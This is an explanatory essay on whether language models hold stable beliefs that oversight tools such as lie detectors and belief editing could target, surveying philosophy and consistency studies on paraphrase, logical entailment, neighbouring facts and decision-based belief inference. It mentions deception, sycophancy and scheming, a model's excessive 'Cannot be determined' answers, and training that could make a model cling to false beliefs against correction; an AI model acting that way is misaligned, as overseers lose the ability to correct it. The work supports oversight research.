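# Do language models hold stable beliefs that oversight could target?

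## What it would take for a language model to hold a belief

Language models are computer programs that continue text, and they are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who use these chatbots readily talk about what the model "thinks" or "knows". Researchers have also built methods for AI oversight (checking and correcting what AI systems do) that assume models have beliefs. A lie detector compares a model's statement with what the model believes, and an editing method tries to replace one belief with another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming are all defined by the beliefs and intentions behind an act. Yet philosophers have no agreed theory of belief, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes applying the concept to machines as controversial,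 partly because doing so may lead people to see a human mind where there is none.

Suppose a user asks a model whether Strasbourg is in France, and the model answers yes. In another chat, the same model answers no, Strasbourg is in Germany. The second answer could be an error by a model that gets Strasbourg right nearly everywhere else. It could reflect a changed belief, if somebody had pasted a report of a new border treaty into the chat. It could be pretence, if the user had asked the model to play an innkeeper in 1900, when the city belonged to Germany. It could be a lie, meaning that the model contradicted what it believes. Or the model may have no belief about Strasbourg at all, and may only have produced plausible text in both chats.

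An overseer would want to ask again after a slip and would be alarmed by a lie, but if the model has no belief, a lie detector has nothing to compare the statement with. The overseer cannot distinguish these cases from the two answers alone. How to distinguish them depends on what a belief is and, before that, on how a model produces an answer.

### Weights, context and activations

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in which developers set them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions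 badly. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, which favours output that people rate as helpful and honest. After that, the weights stay more or less fixed, and every user's conversations run on the same ones.

What differs from chat to chat is the context: all the text the model has before it when it produces its next words. That includes the developer's standing instructions, anything the user has typed or pasted, and the model's own replies so far. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every layer a mechanism called attention lets each token's list take in information from the tokens before it. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. From the last of them it derives a probability for every possible next token,

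P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and the surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again.

So the same weights can give different answers for two reasons. First, the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model puts 97% on "Yes" and 3% on "No", about three in a hundred chats with the same model and text will begin with "No", and what follows will tend to fit that answer because it is now part of the context. Second, different text produces different activations and so different probabilities. The text about the innkeeper of 1900 may push "No" above 90%. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) notes that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones (unless the developer feeds notes from them into the context). An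 instance is the fixed weights together with one particular context, so the two Strasbourg chats are two instances of one model.

Philosophers distinguish standing beliefs, which a person keeps even while asleep, from active beliefs, which are present in current thought. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The weights would store standing beliefs, and the activations would store active ones. They use the distinction to answer an argument against models having beliefs, which draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a creature has a belief only if it can change that belief in response to strong counter-evidence. Frozen weights seem to fail this condition. But models do adjust to information in their context, accepting corrections and often answering better after a few worked examples, so they could meet Helton's condition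 for active beliefs even if they have no standing ones. That alone would make oversight harder, because a belief that exists only in the activations lasts no longer than the chat.

### What counts as believing

Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex enough ways and beliefs and desires best explain that behaviour. Its inner workings are not directly relevant. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone reaches for an umbrella because they believe it is raining and want to stay dry, and an observer can't infer either from the action alone. Cappelen and Dever, whose case Millière and Buckner report, defend a strong view related to this one. They point out that people naturally say a chatbot answered their question, and argue that only something with beliefs and intentions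 can answer, so whatever justifies saying that a chatbot answers also justifies saying that it has beliefs.

Interpretationism risks attributing beliefs to too many things. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, for which being interpretable as a believer is enough, from a supplemented kind that adds background conditions. Some pure versions would attribute beliefs and desires to a thermometer, which the paper gives as a reason to add conditions. It still concludes that every viable version of interpretationism predicts beliefs in language agents, which are programs that let a language model plan and act. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive, but say the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to make sense as the pursuit of goals. In the Strasbourg example, an interpretationist would look for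 one attribution that covers both chats, such as "believes the city is French and is playing an innkeeper". If no such attribution fits across a few hundred chats, the interpretationist would conclude that the model has no belief about the city.

Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner state that carries a proposition and affects what the system does. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that this is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. Millière and Buckner require that the state carry the information and that the system use it, and they illustrate both conditions with grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to continue with "are". It carries the information if one can tell from its activations that the subject is plural, and it uses the information if erasing it makes the model produce the wrong verb. They add that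 a real representation must be able to be wrong, which requires some account of what the state is *supposed* to track. In a well-known experiment that goes beyond grammar, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and could then recover the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations to flip a square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that text prediction can produce an inner map of something other than text, though Othello is a small, closed domain and later work suggests that the map is a patchwork of local rules.

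Sceptics think the vocabulary itself is misleading. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" make people see these systems as more human than they are. The paper's most criticised remark was that a bare-bones model "does not really know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them do that. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that the same reductive reasoning would make a model a mere number cruncher; anyone who prefers the description "next-token predictor" already accepts that higher-level descriptions can be useful, and so has reason to consider even higher-level ones.

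*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explains that Shanahan's remark was about when the word "belief" fits without caveats, and was not meant as a denial. He thinks the word applies most naturally to a creature that can go and find out whether something is true. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back, which a text-only chatbot cannot do. He ranks systems from the bare model, through the chatbot, to systems that see images, fetch web pages, run code or steer a robot, with less need for caution at each step. Many current systems see images and run code, so by his measure the word needs fewer caveats now than when he first warned against it.

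Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by proposing the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers does not claim that the definition captures belief. He grants that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises a more damaging objection. Telling a model to act as a villain inverts its quasi-beliefs at once, and a state that one prompt can invert seems to him more like a prediction about the text at hand than a psychological state. This objection is too quick, since an actor's lines also invert when he plays a villain, and we don't conclude that he has no beliefs. Chalmers holds that a core of consistency is enough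 for a model to have quasi-beliefs, and that it lacks them in the areas where it is inconsistent. Researchers would then need to measure how large that core is.

Oversight needs only a working definition of belief, but one strict enough to exclude the vacuum cleaner. A belief is a state that makes a model treat a proposition as true across many questions and tasks. It is stable if it persists when the wording, task or surrounding text changes in ways irrelevant to whether the proposition is true. For example, a request to answer in rhyme, unlike a report about a treaty, is irrelevant to where Strasbourg is. Belief in this sense does not imply consciousness. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the two are not necessarily linked on most theories of belief.

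### Four tests for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein set out what an internal state would need in order to play this role. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out a person's real opinion don't work on models. One can offer a person a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which bet she takes, but a model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. Its activations, however, can be inspected in full. Herrmann and Levinstein also argue that models offer little behaviour to go on, but that point is out of date because developers now use models as agents that take long series of actions. They suppose that someone has found a candidate state and a way to decode it, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads a property off the activations), and they set four requirements for it.

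The first requirement is accuracy, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well. A state meets this requirement if it distinguishes true statements, such as "Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", across facts the model ought to know. It fails if it does no better than chance. The test works only on settled matters, so it can't include claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though we would like to know a model's view on such questions. Passing also doesn't establish that the state tracks truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on settled matters, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

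They use "coherence" to mean agreement with logic and probability, and between different wordings of one claim. A state passes if it gives the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". If it rates "Seven is larger than two" as certain and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as doubtful, it is unclear what the model is supposed to believe. The test doesn't require knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd, and the readings should reflect that. A state that tracks something other than truth can pass this test too, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

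A state is uniform if one decoding method works across subjects. A method that decodes the model's beliefs about the sizes of numbers should also work for the locations of cities. The state is not uniform if the method works only for numbers, or if the signal for "true" flips to mean "false" when the subject changes. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is for the benefit of the people decoding the beliefs. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still, in some sense, have beliefs.

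The last criterion, use, is that the state must affect the model's behaviour. Suppose a model advises a user who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, its advice depended on the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, they have probably found a label that no later step of the computation uses. This criterion is difficult to apply because beliefs alone do not determine behaviour. An honest model and a deceitful one both do better with true beliefs, but they use them quite differently.

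All four conditions come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that no state in any model meets them well, and in that case they would not find talk of belief very helpful. Their coherence condition covers only beliefs held at one time. They deliberately leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time, because they consider both the philosophy and the measuring techniques too unsettled.

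Friedman and Duede (2026) address this gap in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some task. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and build the whole case on it without believing it. Within one trial, her acceptance would look like belief, because it guides what she does and fits with the rest of her case. The difference appears when the setting changes, because acceptance shifts with what is at stake while belief shifts with the evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that a classifier trained on true and false sentences is too coarse to detect this difference, and that it would also miss beliefs that come in fragments, one for each kind of situation. They propose observing behaviour across many contexts while deliberately varying the evidence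 and the stakes. This seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a model's beliefs are stable, since a reading from a single context could not show that.

### Whether coherence is a fair demand

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether the standards of rationality apply to language models. These standards apply to people, which is why a person who holds contradictory beliefs is irrational, but not to toasters. If they don't apply to language models either, a model that contradicts itself about Strasbourg is not being irrational.

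The case against attributing beliefs to language models starts from the point that something can carry information without believing it. A dictionary contains facts about the world, and tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but neither has beliefs. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not, because beliefs are supposed to be true. On this argument, the standard for the states inside a pretrained model is how well they help predict the training text. A false but simple picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better. The training text is also full of contradictions, so requiring the model's states to be coherent would conflict with learning to predict it.

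Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for pretrained models but reject it for many others. When human raters reward truthful answers in post-training, the training selects inner states for how they contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of their function. A camera that connects a model to its surroundings can have the same effect, as can training text that developers chose *because* it was true. They argue that such models can have beliefs, and that contradictory beliefs are then a fault in them. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true, but reply only that human senses raise a similar puzzle.

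To extend the norm to degrees of belief, they need a number for how strongly a model holds a proposition. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways in which the model might assent, as(p), and all the ways in which it might dissent, ds(p). The degree of belief is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model puts 60% on some form of yes, 20% on some form of no and 20% on declining to answer, its degree of belief is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A model can violate the norm because the figures for p and not-p come from two different questions, so the formula doesn't guarantee that they add up to 1. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street doubt any such formula can work, because they see no way to get from the probability of a word to confidence in a proposition.

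On this account, whether a model has beliefs depends heavily on how it was trained. Two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs at all, if one learned from text that somebody had selected for truth and the other from text that merely happened to be true. That distinction may satisfy a philosopher, but it doesn't help an overseer predict what the two models will do, since they will do the same things. Davidson's older view suits the overseer better. He treats coherence as a condition for having beliefs, so if a model contradicted itself enough about Strasbourg, that would count against its having any belief about the city.

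An overseer can use a model's incoherence as a warning that the model may be wrong about the facts, without first deciding whether the incoherence breaks a norm. One test of coherence is the law of total probability. It requires, for example, that someone who gives rain a 50% chance, and a late train 80% if it rains and 20% if it stays dry, should give a late train 50% overall. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against this law and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. Where a model's incoherence persisted, it was specific to particular questions, was unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and was a sign that the model was wrong about the facts.

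### What oversight can ask of a belief

Oversight methods depend on beliefs in different ways. The weakest requirement is that the belief exists: some state makes the model treat "Strasbourg is in France" as true when it answers questions about currency, train tickets or French law. Without such a state, it makes no sense to say that the model lies. Some methods also need the belief to be stable across contexts. Anyone who tests a model and relies on the result after release needs the state to be the same when the conversation turns to cooking or the user writes in German.

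An overseer may also need to read the belief from the model's answers or activations. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a state can exist and steer the model without anyone being able to decode it, and such a state would not help an overseer catch a lie. Finally, the belief must drive behaviour. A state that is stable and easy to read may still have no effect on what the model does, like the label that no later step uses, and a developer who edits it will have corrected nothing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* combines these two requirements, treating categories such as deception as useful only if people can elicit a model's beliefs and predict its actions from them.

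A belief can meet the other three demands without being stable. If a model's beliefs are fragmented, one could exist, drive what the model does and be easy to read in one kind of conversation, but a different belief would replace it in another kind. A lie detector might work well in either kind of conversation and still mislead anyone who assumed that its reading in one applied to the other. Stability is also the easiest of the four to start testing from outside, since the tester only has to reword the question and ask again.

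## Whether answers survive rewording and logical consequence

Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of phrasings that get the same answer. Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of France in four ways: "What is the capital of France?", "Which city is France's capital?", "Name the French capital" and "Where does the French government sit?" The model answers "Paris" three times and "Lyon" once. With n phrasings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four phrasings make six. Only the three pairs among the "Paris" phrasings match, so the consistency is 3/6, or 50%, even though 75% of the answers were "Paris".

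Testing whether a model's answers survive rewording only works if the reworded questions have the same correct answer. For example, the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but its government sits in The Hague. If a tester treats "What is the capital?" and "Where does the government sit?" as the same question, a model that answers both correctly will look inconsistent.

### Early results

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, ran this test on BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank rather than chat. They compiled 328 sentence patterns, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", covering 38 kinds of fact. To measure consistency, they used only facts with a single right answer and made the task easier by letting the model choose from a list of plausible answers. The most consistent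 model, BERT-large, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs of rewordings. It got 48.1% of the facts right with a standard wording but only 29.5% right with every wording.

They also scored a rule that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact, so it names the same channel whenever it is asked where a television series premiered. The rule was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. It ignores which series the question is about, so perfect consistency can't by itself show that a model has a belief about *Homeland*.

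*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested models with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards. Their answers to paraphrased questions were consistent 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. Some of that gap may come from the questions. The second set asks the model to complete lines such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", and rewords this one by using another version of her name and replacing "award received" with "winner of". Mary Good won several awards, so a model could name a different correct one each time and be counted as inconsistent.

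On the first set, consistency was 91.8% where the model had answered the original question correctly and 61.4% where it had not. The second set showed a smaller gap in the same direction (37.2% against 24.6%). We would expect this if the models had something fairly steady behind the answers they got right and were closer to guessing on the rest. An average over all questions combines both kinds of answer, so it is a poor guide to whether any particular belief is stable.

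### What follows from an answer

A model could accept "A viper is a vertebrate" in every wording and still reject "A viper has a brain", so researchers also test whether models accept the consequences of a claim. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For the entailment check, the tester takes the cases where the model accepts the first claim and counts how often it also accepts the second. For the contrapositive check, the tester takes the cases where the model rejects the second claim, and it should reject the first too. For the negation check, the tester asks whether a claim is true and whether it is false, and the model should give opposite answers.

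The models that Hase and colleagues tested scored 85.6% on entailment and 16.5% on the contrapositive. The two rules are logically equivalent, but the scores have different denominators. Entailment is scored over the pairs where the model accepts the first claim, and the contrapositive over the pairs where it rejects the consequence. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of claims. It accepts the first claim in 97 pairs and also accepts the consequence in 83 of those, so it scores 86% on entailment. It rejects the consequence in the other 14, and also in the 3 pairs where it rejected the first claim. It has then rejected the first claim in only 3 of the 17 pairs where it rejected the consequence, so it scores 18% on the contrapositive. Both scores count the same 14 contradictions as failures. A low contrapositive score can simply mean that the model accepts nearly every first claim.

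In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested much larger models on the same collection of claims. GPT-4 scored 87.3% on the contrapositive and Claude 3 Opus 87.4%, which seems a large improvement on 16.5%. On entailment, however, GPT-4 scored 84.7%, about the same as the small models of 2021. The comparison is also loose because Ward and colleagues removed 593 of the 1,289 test items. Some had the wrong label ("A flower is a plant" was labelled never true), and others, such as "A plant is not a tall plant", were neither always true nor always false.

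Ward and colleagues also improved the test by asking about the connecting claim, such as "A blackbird is a bird", and scoring only the cases where the model accepted it. A model that accepts that vipers are vertebrates but denies that they have brains might not be contradicting itself, because it might not accept that vertebrates have brains.

### Adding consistency from outside

Some researchers accepted that the models were inconsistent and built programs to make their answers more consistent. In *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), the program stores each yes or no from the model with a weight for the model's confidence. A logic solver then compares the answers with a list of weighted rules and resolves conflicts by changing answers or breaking rules, keeping the total weight of what it overrides as small as possible. Suppose, in simplified form, that the model accepts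 "a poodle is a dog" with weight 0.9 and denies "a poodle has a tail" with weight 0.6, and that the rule "dogs have tails" has weight 0.8. These three conflict, and the denial has the lowest weight, so the solver changes that answer to yes.

The program can also add the model's earlier answers to its context. The model wrongly answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but answered no when the program first added "Swallows are not fish" to the context. Both methods made the stored answers more consistent and more accurate, though the test covered only 85 animals and plants, and the researchers had supplied the rules.

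In a follow-up, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), the model supplied the rules itself. A program asked it why, for example, giraffes give live birth. The model produced "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal", and the program then asked whether it accepted each statement. Repeating this step built a network averaging more than 350 statements per question, which a solver then reconciled. Consistency was measured as the share of rules whose conclusion the system accepted, among those whose premises it accepted. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, it rose from 86–88% to about 96%, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

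Making the model's answers consistent did not always make them correct. In one case, the model answered that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. It also answered, correctly, that river deltas could not always provide fresh water, but the solver reversed this answer because doing so restored consistency with the smallest penalty. In another case, the model answered that mountain glaciers could always provide fresh water, but also gave high confidence to the answer that the glaciers would not always be there. The solver kept the second answer and reversed the first. The reversal was wrong according to the answer key, though it arguably fits the word "always" better than the key's answer does.

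Neither program changes the model's weights. The consistent set of beliefs is stored in the program's memory, where an overseer can read and correct it. But that set belongs to the model and program together, so the model still contradicts itself when used without the program.

### Where newer models stand

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using rewordings that had passed two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. The models always picked the most probable token, so random choice could not explain a change. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of one set of hard factual questions right in their original wording, and taking the most common result across wordings gave 38.4%. These scores were close because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. On 29.7% of the questions, at least two wordings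 led to different results. On competition mathematics, that share was 7.7%. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more stable, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

These figures only approximate how often models contradict themselves, because Faghih and colleagues graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted changes of grade. The count includes cases where a model answers one wording and declines another, which isn't a contradiction. It also misses contradictions between two wrong answers, such as Lyon and then Marseille.

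They infer that if a model gets at least one wording right, it probably has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such cases similarly, but grants that it is hard to establish directly whether a model knows a fact. Guessing also produces occasional right answers, and more wordings mean more guesses. An experiment by Faghih and colleagues helps separate unretrieved knowledge from guessing. They had models reword a question several times and then answer it. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its wrong answers barely changed, which suggests it had knowledge it had failed to use. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often, so most of the change was extra guessing.

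GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 date from 2025, but *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that the somewhat newer GPT-5.4 also changes its answers to exam questions when irrelevant text precedes them, such as random characters or unrelated web pages. Again, the changes don't show up in overall accuracy. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports a more encouraging trend, with the most capable models much less likely to give incompatible responses when a question is framed differently.

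*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of logical rewording. Gu and Chen wrote 350 yes-or-no questions and four further versions of each, using operations such as negation, double negation, the contrapositive and the passive voice. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right in the original version, and the percentage it got right in all five versions. The last three columns show the percentage it got right in both the original and the named version.

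| Model | Original | All five | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
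| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Getting all five right is a strict standard. A model that answered each version correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right on only 86% of questions, which is about the rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.4-mini is the exception, and its errors cluster on the contrapositive and double negation. Gu and Chen conclude that logical operations, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency. That fits the results for the OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made about as many errors on the passive voice as on the contrapositive.

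Language models have become much better at handling simple negation. Elazar and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which models tended to produce both a fact and its negation. In Gu and Chen's test, every model gave correct, opposite answers to a question and its negation at least 92% of the time.

### When the question is the problem

One of Gu and Chen's questions is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A model that answers no has probably lost track of the negations, as many people would. That mistake gives us little reason to think it has no settled view about cats. When Gu and Chen turned GPT-5.4's reasoning up to high, its consistency on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, so the earlier failures are better evidence of how the model processed the sentences than of what it believed.

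Extra reasoning also lowered GPT-5.4's consistency on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250 and was wrong every time. This is excessive caution rather than a reversal of belief. Many of the other questions supply their own premises ("If it is raining, then the ground is wet. It is raining."), so they test whether a model can draw a conclusion without relying on its beliefs about the world.

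Negated questions can also bias a model's answer. "Is it not correct that…?" invites agreement, and chatbots tend to agree with users. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore pairs "Is it true that…?" with "Is it false that…?", which is less leading. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checks each negated question for grammar, ambiguity and whether the "not" applies to the intended part of the sentence. A contradiction that remains after precautions like these is better evidence against a stable belief.

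### Knowing the facts nearby

Consistent answers can also be misleading, because a model may have memorised one sentence so thoroughly that it repeats the answer under any wording, without connecting it to any related knowledge. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by adding interfering text to 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always named Marcelo Viana until the added text showed other agents agreeing on Jacob Palis. Across the 995 questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

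To predict which answers would hold, Xu and colleagues asked about neighbouring facts, such as things one would need to know about the person in the answer or things that follow from it. They collected about eight neighbours per question. The neighbour-consistency score is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is how often the model gets the target question right over repeated attempts, and p₁ to pₘ are the same figures for its m neighbours. If a model always gets the target right and gets three neighbours right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3), or about 0.71. A single neighbour that it never gets right brings the score to zero.

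Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35% by this score among questions that the models had originally answered with perfect consistency. After a single piece of interference from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the top group and 28.8% in the bottom group. The falls for its reasoning version were 11.3% and 22.6%, and two other models showed gaps of about ten points. Checking the neighbours therefore provides information that repeating the question misses, though models often abandoned even well-supported answers. The gap did not shrink reliably as models grew from 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

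However, giving way is sometimes reasonable. If several apparently competent colleagues say Palis, that is some evidence for Palis, and a stable belief only has to withstand changes that have no bearing on the truth. Another of the tests avoids this problem by surrounding a question whose answer is, say, Newton with true statements about Leibniz, which give no reason to change the answer. A high score also doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised Viana's whole encyclopaedia entry would get the neighbouring questions right too. Still, the more neighbouring questions a model gets right, and the more varied they are, the less it matters to an overseer whether the result is called belief or memorisation.

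Two other results support this. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that a Llama model followed contradictory text 57% of the time on facts it had first answered correctly, and 83% of the time on facts it had got wrong. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used activations to measure how well each belief holds up alongside the other things a model considers plausible. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, beliefs that scored lower on this measure moved more when a user challenged them than higher-scoring beliefs that the model held equally strongly.

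Developers can also train this kind of resistance. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that a model had got wrong, taught it the answers, and then trained it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. With interfering text before the question, the model answered correctly 60.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They warn that the same training could make a model hold on to a false belief despite evidence against it. An overseer who needs to correct the model would then face a false belief that passes every test of stability.

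## Whether one degree of belief predicts a model's answers and choices

Tests of rewording and consequence compare a model's answers with each other. But a belief should also guide choices, and it usually comes in degrees. Someone who thinks rain is 25% likely might take an umbrella but wouldn't cancel a picnic. If a model has degrees of belief, one number should predict both what it says and what it chooses. This idea has a basis in decision theory, as the computer scientist Bryan Wilder explains in a blog post. Savage's theorem shows that anyone with coherent enough preferences acts as if they had given each possibility a probability and each outcome a value, and picked the option with the highest average value. Those probabilities can count as the person's beliefs.

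Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has chronic kidney disease at 25%. If the instruction is to screen anyone whose chance is at least 20%, the model should recommend screening. If the threshold is 33.3%, it should not. The same choice can take the form of a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. At probability p, the average gain is

p × r − (1 − p),

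which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4 the bet is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 points, so the model should accept. With r = 2 it is worth −0.25 points, so the model should decline.

A third version states how harmful each error is. Suppose the probability that the patient is sick is 0.25. If missing a sick patient is four times as harmful as screening a healthy one, the expected harm is 0.25 × 4 = 1 without screening and 0.75 with it, so the model should screen. If missing a sick patient is only twice as harmful, the expected harm is 0.5 without screening and 0.75 with it, so the model should not screen.

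| Threshold | Gain from a winning bet (a losing one costs 1) | Cost of a missed case (a needless test costs 1) | Right choice at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 | Act |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Act |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | Act |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 | Decline |

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Wilder and the economist Alex Smolin built a test around these matched choices in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads a description of a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average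 result.

Each case came with sixteen prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these gave no guidance (would you vote to eliminate this player?), and the other twelve used the four thresholds, four bets and four error costs in the table.

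Smolin and Wilder then assumed that behind the sixteen answers to each case lies a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which is the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no choice j, they linked z to the chance of a yes by

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The ratio −αⱼ/βⱼ fixes the value of z at which the model is as likely to act as not, and βⱼ fixes how sharply it switches there. If a model switches at 20% and z is 25%, it acts 70% of the time when β is 3 and 95% of the time when β is 10. If it switches at 33.3%, it acts 23% or 2% of the time. They treated the probability that the model states as a noisy reading whose average is z, which puts z on the scale of ordinary probabilities.

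Requiring β to be positive means that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, the test could not fail. The first sixteen decimal places of z could record the sixteen answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and z would then predict every answer perfectly while having nothing to do with belief. Wilder makes the more general point that any behaviour looks rational if an observer may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the answers are independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything that the answers to one case have in common.

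They estimated the α and β values on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

### How well the number predicts

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model gave different outputs. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. For yes-or-no outputs, concordance is the same as AUROC, a common score for classifiers.

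The most capable of the nine models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and z explained 60–90% of the variation in their outputs. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and weak models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and allowing a more flexible relationship between z and the choices. Neither change improved the predictions. A second number should have helped if, for example, a model's votes in Werewolf had depended on both its suspicion of a player and a separate dislike of that player.

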